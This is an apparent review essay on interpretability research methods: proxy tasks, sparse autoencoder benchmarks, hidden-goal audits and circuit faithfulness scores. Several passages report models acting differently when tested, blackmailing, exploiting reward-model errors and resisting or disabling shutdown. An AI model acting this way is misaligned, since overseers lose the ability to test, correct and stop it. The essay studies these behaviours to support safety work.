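| Long-term aim | Proxy task on a current model | How the result could mislead |
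|---|---|---|
| Stop models behaving differently when tested | Suppress one model's awareness that it is in a test | The intervention may change behaviour by another route |
| Find hidden goals | Plant a goal and ask people who don't know it to find it | A planted goal may be easier to find than a natural one |
| Detect deception | Detect lies in natural situations, such as when a model has faked its test results | The examples may not be real deception |
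| Control what a model learns from data with a misleading cue that nobody can remove | Put the cue in every training example and stop the model from learning it | The fix may work only for this cue |

The first task comes from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's usual alignment tests, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. It had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it did. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one implying a test and one implying a real user, and subtracted the difference during later runs:

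v = h_test − h_user and h′ = h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Researchers call this kind of intervention steering and v a steering vector. SAE features did no better here than this one pair of prompts, even though the field had hoped that SAEs would supply cleaner directions for concepts.

A proxy task can also test understanding directly. Google DeepMind accepts any falsifiable prediction that follows from an explanation, as long as researchers don't express the result only in the terms of interpretability. "This SAE feature has a causal effect, and its top examples are about tests" is weaker evidence than "steering with a vector made from prompts about tests increases blackmail". The second statement describes behaviour observable without accepting any theory of features.

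### Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines

One task that changed the team's view compared an ordinary linear probe, which can use every entry of an activation vector, with a sparse SAE probe, which uses only a few SAE features. If each feature stands for one concept, the SAE probe should rely less on accidental patterns in its training data and work better on unfamiliar data, but this prediction mostly failed.

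In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. SAE probes with about 20 features did well on prompts like those in the training data but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Google DeepMind mentions a partial exception: SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information, though they did worse when the text was only in English.

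In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared many methods on a much larger set of concepts. For each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models, they took 500 concepts from the published labels of SAE features. This should have favoured the SAEs, because some SAE feature supposedly represents each concept. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it. The texts without it included difficult cases that used a related word in another sense.

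The benchmark has two parts. In detection, each method has to tell texts with a concept from texts without it, and AUROC is again the score. In steering, each method tries to make the model bring the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

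3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f).

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "baseball" and ignore the question.

One simple baseline, difference-in-means, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Researchers can use the resulting direction for both detection and steering. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) that takes relatively little compute. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction for detection and steering together. The table shows averages over the two models and their layers.

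| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Much of the SAEs' poor result in detection comes from the labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated 144 training examples, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But a classifier that only counted words, without using the model's activations, scored 0.914 (last row). The language model that wrote the texts evidently used words distinctive enough to make activations almost unnecessary for detection.

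The linear probe is among the best methods for detecting concepts but almost the worst for steering. A direction that can be used to detect a concept does not necessarily make the model write about it, and neither task shows how the model uses the concept when nobody intervenes.

Prompting outperforms other steering methods by a wide margin, partly because developers train these models to follow instructions. This advantage is a good reason to use a prompt to get text about baseball, but a weaker reason to doubt that an SAE feature represents baseball.

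### How far better labels rescue the features

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether *AxBench* had been unfair to SAEs. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts by topic. For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and looked for the tag whose posts it picked out best. They also discarded features with little apparent influence on the output and kept the 50 best matches between features and tags.

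With these labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA's published score on several of the websites but still scored below prompting. Features and prompts scored nearly the same on the rating for the concept alone. Dropping the check for influence on the output made only a modest difference. So features that Jørgensen and Hansen chose only because they were active on the right posts tended to produce the right topic when amplified.

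This is good evidence that some SAE features have accurate labels and a causal effect that matches them. The comparison with LoRA is less convincing, because LoRA was scored on the concepts in *AxBench*, whereas the SAE features were scored on concepts they already matched well. Prompting also scored higher on the new labels, possibly because they were simpler, and LoRA might have too. The selection also changes what is being tested, since *AxBench* starts with a concept and requires a feature for it, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with the features and keep those that fit some concept well.

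Neither study tests SAEs on what Nanda thinks they do best, which is suggesting hypotheses when researchers don't know what is going on in a model. Nanda says they do worse than probes and steering vectors when the concept is known in advance. *AxBench* supplies the concept, so a method gets no credit for suggesting one that nobody had thought of.

Pragmatists generally respond to such results by advising researchers to try the simplest methods first. Google DeepMind recommends starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complicated only when these fail. This builds baselines into the research, but it doesn't replace null models.

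### Auditing a model with a planted goal

In an auditing test, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal, and investigators who don't know the goal are scored on whether they find it. The test has a ground truth because the first group knows the answer independently of any method the investigators use. But the first group knows only the goal they trained for, not how the network stores or pursues it.

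The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model on invented documents about errors supposedly made by reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. One such error was giving higher ratings to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general goal of getting high ratings from reward models, not just a list of habits.

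Four teams investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. Their methods included SAEs, prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the goal.

The result is consistent with the idea that access to a model's internals helps, but four teams are too few to establish this. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was the team without access. The three successful teams also had the training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the weights. Google DeepMind points out that a small fraction of this data consisted of the obviously suspicious documents used to plant the goal. Some solutions were therefore in effect elaborate searches for texts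 on a suspicious topic. If a goal arose by accident, the training data might contain no such documents.

To measure what an interpretability tool adds, researchers would have to run the same audit with and without it, keeping everything else the same. If seven of ten teams found the goal with an SAE and six of ten found it without one, the seven successes would be weak evidence that the SAE helped. This comparison is especially important because some strong methods don't use the model's internals. In a prefill attack, for example, researchers force the model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret is" and let it continue. Google DeepMind reports that these attacks were the best available method for extracting secret knowledge.

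Constructed models may also have quirks that don't carry over to leading models, a weakness the pragmatists largely concede. Google DeepMind therefore leaves them off its list of generally promising settings, along with toy models and GPT-2 small. It still considers models built to show one specific property good enough for useful projects, and wants researchers to look for flaws in how people build them. It also suggests testing methods on information hidden in real models, for instance by trying to extract harmful knowledge from a model trained to refuse requests for it. This avoids relying on a model built for the test, but investigators then need another way to confirm that what they extract is correct.

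### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December, a year after Google DeepMind's post, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team's main goal had been to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. According to the update, the team now concentrates on research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its text and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise, at several levels of abstraction.

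One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, the simple methods that Google DeepMind recommends trying first will detect less, and researchers will have more need for methods that inspect activations.

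Another reason is the growing number of real incidents, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Lindsey notes that investigations of these incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which parts of the situation led to its decision.

These reasons explain why Anthropic needs interpretability, but not how it will know whether an answer is right. If an investigator gives the wrong cause for a real incident, there is no planted goal to check the answer against. The best available test is often to predict what would have prevented the behaviour and try it, as in the AISI replay, where telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person did not stop the attack.

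### When a useful method rests on a false explanation

Success at a task may not settle which explanation is correct. Suppose researchers subtract the test-awareness vector from Sonnet 4.5 and see misbehaviour rise from 0 to 8%. The intended explanation is that the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. However, the vector might also carry something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it causes misbehaviour directly. Both explanations predict the rise, but only the first implies that the model would misbehave in real use.

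Google DeepMind doesn't think the second account is true of this case but says researchers must check for it. It adds that several steering vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone. A team that searched for the vector with the largest effect on blackmail might therefore find one that causes blackmail directly. It is safer to choose the vector by how well it suppresses awareness of the test, then measure the rate of misbehaviour without optimising for it.

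The same principle makes one of the team's findings about SAEs more persuasive. The team found features that seemed to activate according to whether the model knew facts about a person or thing. Steering with them made a model invent facts about unknown entities or say "I don't know" to easy questions. Many arbitrary vectors could disturb a model's answers in this way, but the team had found these features through a search that didn't involve refusals, so the effect on refusals was a real test of their proposal.

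Pragmatists can also reply that they do not need a complete explanation. In another study, the Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. If it had been acting on a strong drive to preserve itself, at least some resistance should have continued.

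Like the AISI replay, this finding shows what information changes the behaviour but not which circuit produces it. That is enough for someone who only has to write a better prompt. However, the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clarified prompt.

### When a proxy stops tracking its aim

A proxy task can start out well chosen and become misleading as researchers optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score highly on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically without writing any.

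Anthropic's alignment tests were meant to measure how Sonnet 4.5 would behave in real use, but the model could recognise tests, so the results were no longer a reliable guide. Anthropic noticed because a misbehaviour rate of 0% was too good to believe. If the rate had fallen from 8% to 5%, it might well have looked like ordinary progress.

The team recommends continually asking how the proxy could diverge from the aim, testing on different kinds of data, and changing the task when it no longer fits. This is sensible, but the team doesn't specify what should trigger a change. Researchers could reserve a second task for the same aim and never tune a method on it. If scores on the first task keep rising while scores on the second stay flat, the first has probably stopped measuring what researchers care about. This check fails if both tasks share a flaw. For example, two lie-detection benchmarks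 might both contain only explicit admissions.

Some critics think that choosing a better task would not solve the problem. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers can't pursue both understanding and a metric, because the metric comes to dominate. It cites natural language autoencoders, which put activations into words, as a tool that serves neither purpose well. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objects that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that research planned around foreseeable benefits may miss the most important discoveries.

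The team grants that this might be true, and agrees that some of the field should follow its curiosity. But it expects researchers to do too much of this work anyway, because they enjoy it. Its compromise is to let people explore freely for about two weeks and then look for a task that could show whether they have found anything. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic works more loosely and uses objective tasks mainly as a final check. In one project, its researchers spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to it. That finally gave them something to test, such as whether holding the model to that direction makes it harder to manipulate.

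## Does a higher faithfulness score pick out the better circuit?

Researchers who judge circuits by behaviour use faithfulness scores both to guide a search and to choose among the circuits it returns. If the worse of two circuits can score higher, a better search won't help, because it will only find circuits with higher scores. This problem matters less to researchers who hold the other views, since they already ask for evidence beyond the score, such as interchange interventions or tests on networks with a known mechanism.

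### Earlier warnings

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* listed six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to ablate whole parts or single connections
- which replacement values to use
- at which token positions to ablate
- whether to remove a signal from a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

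No two of the seven earlier studies the paper reviewed made all six choices the same way. Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87% for their Mary-and-John (IOI) circuit. Changing only the replacement values, the token positions and whether to ablate parts or connections gave that circuit scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%.

A circuit's faithfulness score even depends on whether the averaging across prompts comes before or after the division by the model's result. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 on the first and 1 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 89%, while averaging the two prompts' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%.

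The same study found that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation even when the program is known. In the compiled model that computes the share of "x" tokens, one connection carries only token positions to the attention head, and these are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the connection can be left out. Conmy and colleagues had used an answer key based on zero ablation to test search methods that resample, and the methods seemed to make mistakes. With an answer key for resampling, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

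An average score can also hide prompts on which a circuit fails badly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched a million pairs of prompts and replacement prompts per task for the worst cases. For IOI, when the paired prompts had the same place and object, the KL divergence between model and circuit averaged 0.59 but reached 8.83. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob are at the house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model answers "Stephen", while the circuit strongly prefers "Jacob". Many of the worst prompts involved a necklace or a kiss, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to the object. The circuit for naming a later year had a worst case of only 0.60.

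These findings don't show that faithfulness scores rank circuits in the wrong order, because changing the ablation might raise or lower every circuit's score without changing their ranking.

### Testing the order directly

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares pairs of circuits of the same size, so that neither has the advantage of keeping more of the network. It uses fourteen tasks, each with a reference circuit. Four tasks are in pretrained language models, where the reference is the published circuit. The other ten are in InterpBench models, which researchers trained to follow a known program, and there the reference is the planted circuit.

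| Task | Size of reference circuit | Agreement with the model (Q) |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 963 edges | 99.0% |
| Later year | 235 edges | 99.7% |
| Python documentation (Docstring) | 24 edges | 34.0% |
| Completing acronyms | 8 attention heads | 87.7% |
| Ten InterpBench tasks | 72 to 587 edges | 97.3 to 100% |

Each circuit gets two numbers. The faithfulness score F is the negative KL divergence from the full model, averaged over 100 validation prompts. The second number, Q, is the share of answers on 100 separate test prompts that match the full model's, including its mistakes. Geng and colleagues run the circuit three times on each test prompt, with replacement activations from three different donor prompts. When a prompt has one answer,

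Q(S) = (1/300) Σ_x Σ_d 1[circuit S, with donor d, gives the model's answer on x].

For the later-year task, Q instead counts how often the circuit names a later year. F can use resampling, mean or zero ablation, but Q always uses resampling. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W the one with the lower Q, the score misranks the pair when

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B).

To test the score without any search algorithm, Geng and colleagues randomly replaced between one component and 75% of the components in the reference circuits with others from outside the circuit. Under resampling, F misranked 4.4 to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits on the four pretrained-model tasks, and 0.7 to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. The rate could be much higher under zero ablation. On the later-year task, it rose from 4.4 to 53.4%, and in misranked pairs, the Q of the circuit that F ranked higher was 25.5 percentage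 points lower on average.

They then ran four search methods 30 times per task: EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, a version of subnetwork probing that selects edges. For the pretrained-model tasks, the table shows how often F misranked two circuits from the same method and, in brackets, the average loss in Q (in percentage points) from following F in those cases.

| Search method | Resampling | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
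|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

These rates slightly understate the problem, because about 15% of the pairs tied on Q and could not be misranked. Among the other pairs, F scored the worse circuit higher 21% of the time under resampling, 33% under mean ablation and 49% under zero ablation. Random guessing would give 50%, so F under zero ablation provided almost no information about which circuit in a pair had the higher Q.

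Changing the formula for F hardly helped. Under resampling, scores based on KL divergence misranked 18.0% of the pairs, compared with 17.6% for the difference in probability and 16.4% for the logit difference.

### How much the wrong choice costs

Most of the losses under resampling were small. Of the 959 misranked pairs from the pretrained-model searches, half had a loss of at most 0.67 percentage points, and only 36 had one of 5 points or more. In the InterpBench models, the median loss was 0.11 points.

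A gap of 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. If one circuit differs from the model on three answers and another on five, a different set of 100 prompts could easily reverse their order. Geng and colleagues counted every such reversal, however small the gap in Q, so some of the misrankings under resampling probably come from the choice of test prompts rather than a fault in the score. Only 0.7% of all pairs were both misranked and at least 5 points apart.

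Zero ablation did worse, misranking 2,192 of the same pairs. Of these, 506 had a loss of at least 5 points, which is almost a tenth of all pairs. Under resampling, F is a reasonable way to reject a clearly worse circuit but a poor way to choose between two good ones, and under zero ablation it is unreliable for both.

### How ablation changes the circuit's own parts

Geng and colleagues attribute this to what they call context distortion. The parts of the model that ablation leaves in place still compute in the usual way, but some of their inputs are now replacement values. A circuit may then score higher because it handles unusual inputs well, even if it explains the model's normal behaviour less well.

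Suppose a part inside the circuit computes

h = ReLU(x + c − 1),

where x is the signal it processes and c comes from outside the circuit. If c is 1 on every normal prompt, the part passes on any positive x unchanged. Zero ablation sets c to 0, so the output becomes ReLU(x − 1), which is zero whenever x is 1 or less. The circuit seems to have lost the signal even though the part works as before. Resampling does no harm here, because c is also 1 on the donor prompt. It would do harm if the part needed a value of c that varied from prompt to prompt.

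Other work supports the idea that interventions can create unusual conditions. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move activations away from the values a network normally produces, and that these shifts are sometimes harmful. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added dormant pathways, like the one in Makelov and colleagues' copying network, to four pretrained models and made sure that normal test prompts never activated them. On a task about gendered pronouns, 81 to 100% of the successful swaps that DAS found drew most of their effect from these pathways, except when Liu and Chen kept every neuron within its normal range.

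In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, by contrast, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. The rate was about 30% for one restricted form of DAS in Qwen2.5-7B. These checks can miss unusual combinations of individually normal values. They also test swaps at only one place, whereas a circuit test can replace thousands of signals at once. Liu and Chen therefore show that the problem can occur, but not how often it affects faithfulness scores.

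### Restoring signals from the normal run

If unusual inputs cause a misranking, giving the circuits back some of their normal inputs should correct it. Geng and colleagues tried this on 100 misranked pairs from the searches:

1. They ran the full model on each prompt and stored the signals on all its connections.
2. They grouped the connections outside the circuits by the part that receives them.
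3. They chose 80% of these groups at random and restored their stored signals, leaving all other replacements as they were. They made ten random choices and checked each on the validation prompts.
4. They repeated this with 40, 20, 10 and 5% of the groups, normally choosing from within the first set that had worked at the level before.
5. They applied every set that had worked to the test prompts and counted a success only if F now preferred the circuit with the higher original Q on both sets of prompts.

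At least one restoration reversed the misranking in 96 of the 100 cases. This included 49 of the 50 cases that used resampling.

| Groups restored | Cases reversed (of 100) | Median connections restored |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92 | 283 |
| 40% | 87 | 128 |
| 20% | 82 | 83.5 |
| 10% | 66 | 31 |
| 5% | 60 | 17 |

In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough to change the ranking. This typically meant restoring the missing inputs to a single part. The circuits did not change, so these rankings depended on a few signals from outside the circuits.

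### What the restoration test leaves open

Geng and colleagues chose the 100 cases for the test. Each pair had to differ in Q by at least 0.5 percentage points, and F had to misrank it on both the validation and the test prompts. These conditions exclude many reversals due to chance, but the 96% success rate therefore applies only to persistent misrankings.

A more serious gap is the lack of a control. The search made up to 50 attempts per case, and many of the original rankings were close. In half of the misranked pairs from the pretrained-model searches under resampling, the two values of F differed by at most 0.04. If any small change to the signals had an independent one-in-ten chance of reversing such a ranking, ten attempts would reverse it at least once in 65% of cases, and 50 attempts would do so in 99.5%. Checking on test prompts shows that a reversal holds for new prompts, but it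 doesn't show that normal signals caused it.

Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no matched random controls. One control would restore signals in correctly ranked pairs and count how often F then ranks the worse circuit higher. Another would change the same connections using signals from a different donor prompt. If either reversed rankings nearly as often, the test would show that close rankings are fragile, not that the score fails because of context distortion.

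Restored signals can also contain information that the circuit would not have computed, especially when 80% of the groups are restored. Geng and colleagues found that F came to agree with the original Q after the restoration, but they did not measure Q again, so they don't know which circuit would match the model's answers better under the restored conditions.

### Whether Q identifies the better circuit

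Q is also an ablation score. When F uses resampling, as Q does, both circuits are distorted in the same way, so distortion alone can't explain why the scores disagree. The scores still differ in the prompts used and in what they measure, since F is calculated from all the output probabilities and Q only from the top answer.

Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives 0.95 and 0.05. The first has a KL divergence of only 0.007 but the wrong top answer, while the second has the right top answer but a divergence of 0.69. The second circuit therefore does better on Q, even though the first does better on F and is arguably the better copy of the model. Geng and colleagues recognise that the two measures can differ in this way, and that a high Q doesn't show that a circuit has the model's mechanism.

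When F uses zero ablation and Q uses resampling, a disagreement between them does not by itself show which is wrong. The InterpBench models can help because their mechanism is known. In one of these models, Geng and colleagues made 30 rival circuits, each by replacing 75% of the planted circuit's edges. The rivals matched the model's answers only 11% of the time on average, compared with 99.9% for the planted circuit. Yet all 30 scored higher than the planted circuit on F with zero ablation, while none did with resampling. This is good evidence against using zero ablation to rank circuits in that model, and it doesn't depend on tiny differences in Q.

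However, to run the planted circuits as sets of edges, Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each planted part, which in one model turned 30 listed edges into 587. This was reasonable because keeping only the listed edges could leave out some of the planted computation. But Makou and colleagues found in their own circuits that keeping all outgoing connections can raise measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The high values of Q in InterpBench are therefore weak evidence of how well a small, precisely specified set of edges would do.

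On Docstring, by contrast, the published circuit matches the model only 34% of the time, and the circuits from the four search methods average 28 to 37%. A "better" circuit here is one that fails slightly less often, so a misranking is hardly a failure to recognise the right explanation. But misrankings also occur on IOI, where the published circuit reaches 99%, so removing Docstring wouldn't eliminate them.

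The low figure also depends partly on the test. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, tested the published Docstring circuit as a set of whole attention heads. When the model was right, the circuit gave the same answer 77% of the time under mean ablation but only 47% under resampling.

### Errors that a high average hides

A circuit can have a Q of 99% and still fail to reproduce the model's mistakes. GPT-2 small gave the wrong name on 884 of the 100,000 IOI prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test set. At that rate, a test with 100 prompts will typically contain about one error, which is too few to show whether a circuit reproduces them.

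Zhang and colleagues measured agreement between circuit and model separately for prompts the model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. Under mean ablation, the published IOI circuit and the circuits from three search methods matched 97.3 to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4 to 41.7% of its errors. All three methods searched for circuits that match the model's full output, rather than circuits that give the right answer.

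Zhang and colleagues recovered some of the missing errors by adding 63 combinations of attention head and position to the published circuit. On new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75% of the errors, up from 14%, while agreement on right answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced 17% to 41% of the errors, so the choice of heads mattered.

Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack", the extended circuit returned to the correct name in 107 of 137 cases. This fits uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that the published circuit omits parts that respond to the object.

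The improvement would barely raise an overall agreement score. Across 26,000 prompts, the extended circuit gained 137 matches on errors and lost 106 on right answers, a net gain of about 0.1 percentage points.

### What to report with a faithfulness score

Someone who uses a faithfulness score to support a circuit or to compare two circuits should report:

- **The complete test.** This includes the parts or edges ablated, the replacement values and their source, the token positions, and how the score is averaged. If the circuit is a set of edges, the test should ablate edges.
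- **The ranking under more than one ablation.** If resampling and mean ablation favour different circuits, the evidence does not settle which is better. Zero ablation alone should not decide.
- **The uncertainty of the difference.** Researchers can resample the test prompts many times, keeping both circuits' results for each prompt together, and see how often the order changes. They should compare circuits of the same size, or report results at several sizes.
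- **Agreement on right and wrong answers separately.** The number of prompts in each group matters too, since one or two errors are not enough to judge. A match on an error should mean the same wrong answer, not just any wrong answer.
- **Bad cases as well as the average.** By uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's calculation, 1,282 independent samples are enough to put an upper limit on the 95th percentile of the divergence with 95% confidence, using the 96th percentile of the sample as the limit.
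- **Results from repeated searches.** Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that appear in most runs. They also recommend testing each circuit on the inputs used to find the others before treating a difference in edges as a difference in mechanism.

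## Do feature scores track the features a network really has?

Researchers can score a circuit against the model's own output, but they have no list of the features that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is supposed to find. They use indirect scores, and often choose between SAE designs based on small differences in those scores. SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, now includes many of them. Several studies in 2026 examined whether an SAE that scores higher has recovered more of the true features. These studies call the entries in an SAE's dictionary "latents", a term that leaves open whether an entry matches anything the network represents.

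### Scores that need no answer key

The simplest score is reconstruction, usually in the form of explained variance:

1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²).

Here x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it and x̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means the SAE does no better than always returning the average. The score measures only how closely the latents add up to the original activation, so a high score doesn't show that they are the right latents.

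Sparse probing starts from a concept with known labels, such as the language of a text. Researchers pick the few latents whose activity differs most between examples with and without the concept, then train a probe on those alone. If a single latent is enough for high accuracy, it may correspond to the concept. SAE probes generally perform worse than ordinary linear probes, but researchers use them here to compare SAEs with each other.

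RAVEL tests whether researchers can edit one attribute of an entity without changing the others. They express a model's activation on "Paris" as latents and replace some of these, chosen by a learned mask, with their values from "Tokyo". If the edit succeeds, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. Replacing every latent would change both the country and the language, so it would score only about one half.

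Automated interpretation uses language models to describe latents and to test the descriptions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini up to 15 passages on which a latent was most active and asked for a short description. A separate GPT-4o mini then read 100 passages, 50 that activated the latent and 50 random ones that didn't. The score was how accurately it predicted, from the description, which passages activated the latent.

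### How a vague description can score well

Suppose a latent is active only on passages containing the word "plaintiff", and a language model describes it as "legal text". The judge then predicts that the latent is active on every legal passage. A hit is an active passage that the judge predicts is active, and a false alarm is an inactive passage that it predicts is active. Suppose also that 2% of inactive passages in ordinary text are about law.

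| Test passages | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 active, 50 random inactive | 50 | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 active, 50 legal but inactive | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 active, 99,900 random inactive | 100 | 1,998 | 98% | 5% |

Precision is the share of the judge's positive predictions that are right. Recall, the share of active passages found, is 100% in every row because the description covers all of them. The first row is the standard test, which uses random passages and so rarely reveals that the description is too broad. In the second row, the test uses near misses, and accuracy falls to chance. In the third, the mix is more natural, with one passage in 1,000 active. Accuracy is still 98%, but only because nearly all passages are inactive and easy to reject. When the judge predicts that the latent is active, it is wrong 19 times out of 20.

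The F1 score combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 is 0.99 in the first row, 0.67 in the second and 0.09 in the third. Even a high F1 in all three would only show that the description fits the latent, which could still be a mixture that the network doesn't use.

### Artificial activations with known features

Because the true features of a real network are unknown, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses synthetic activations built from known features. Its standard data set has 16,384 features, each with a known direction in a 768-dimensional space. The directions are random, and a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with the one closest to it. Of these features, 10,880 are arranged in 128 hierarchies, like the one in which "golden retriever" is a kind of "dog" and "dog" is a kind of "animal".

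The software produces each activation in four steps:

1. It draws a number from a bell curve for every feature, with slight correlations between features. A feature becomes active if its number exceeds a threshold. A feature meant to be active 40% of the time has a threshold of 0.25, and one meant to be active once in 2,000 times has a threshold of 3.29, before corrections for the family trees.
2. It gives each active feature i a strength cᵢ, usually somewhere around 4 or 5.
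3. It applies the trees. A feature becomes inactive if its parent is inactive, and at most one child of the same parent can stay active, since an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. A strongly active parent also makes its child stronger.
4. It multiplies each direction dᵢ by its strength and adds the results to a constant vector b:

a = Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ + b.

On average, 34 features are active at a time. The SAE sees only the finished vectors.

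Two scores measure recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that maximize total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine similarity of their directions. F1 scores each latent as a detector for the true feature it matches best. The scores can disagree. If a latent has exactly the right direction but is active twice as often as its feature, it can contribute 1 to the MCC average while its F1 is only 0.67.

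The family trees can make a wrong dictionary score better than the right one on the SAE's training objective. For example, suppose the feature "dog" has direction (1, 0) and the feature "golden retriever" has direction (0, 1), both with strength 1. Golden retrievers produce the activation (1, 1), because they are also dogs, while other dogs produce (1, 0).

| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty on a golden retriever |
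|---|---|---|
| True directions: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Learned directions: (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The second dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly and has a lower penalty, so training favours it. But its first latent is active for every dog except golden retrievers. Researchers call this feature absorption. If half the dogs are golden retrievers, the latent's recall for "dog" is 50% and its F1 is 0.67. Someone who reads the passages that activate it most would see only dogs and would probably label it "dog".

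### Better reconstruction with worse features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each. Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, recovered features best, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but reconstructed activations poorly. Matching pursuit SAEs, which repeatedly pick the latent that best fits what remains of the activation, had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1.

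To find out why, the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so their directions overlapped more. Reconstruction got worse for the other designs but improved for matching pursuit, even as its MCC and F1 fell. A matching pursuit SAE repeatedly chooses the latent that best fits the remainder, and when many directions overlap, it has more ways to reduce the error with a latent whose feature wasn't active. Explained variance can therefore improve because recovery got worse, and nobody could detect this on a real language model.

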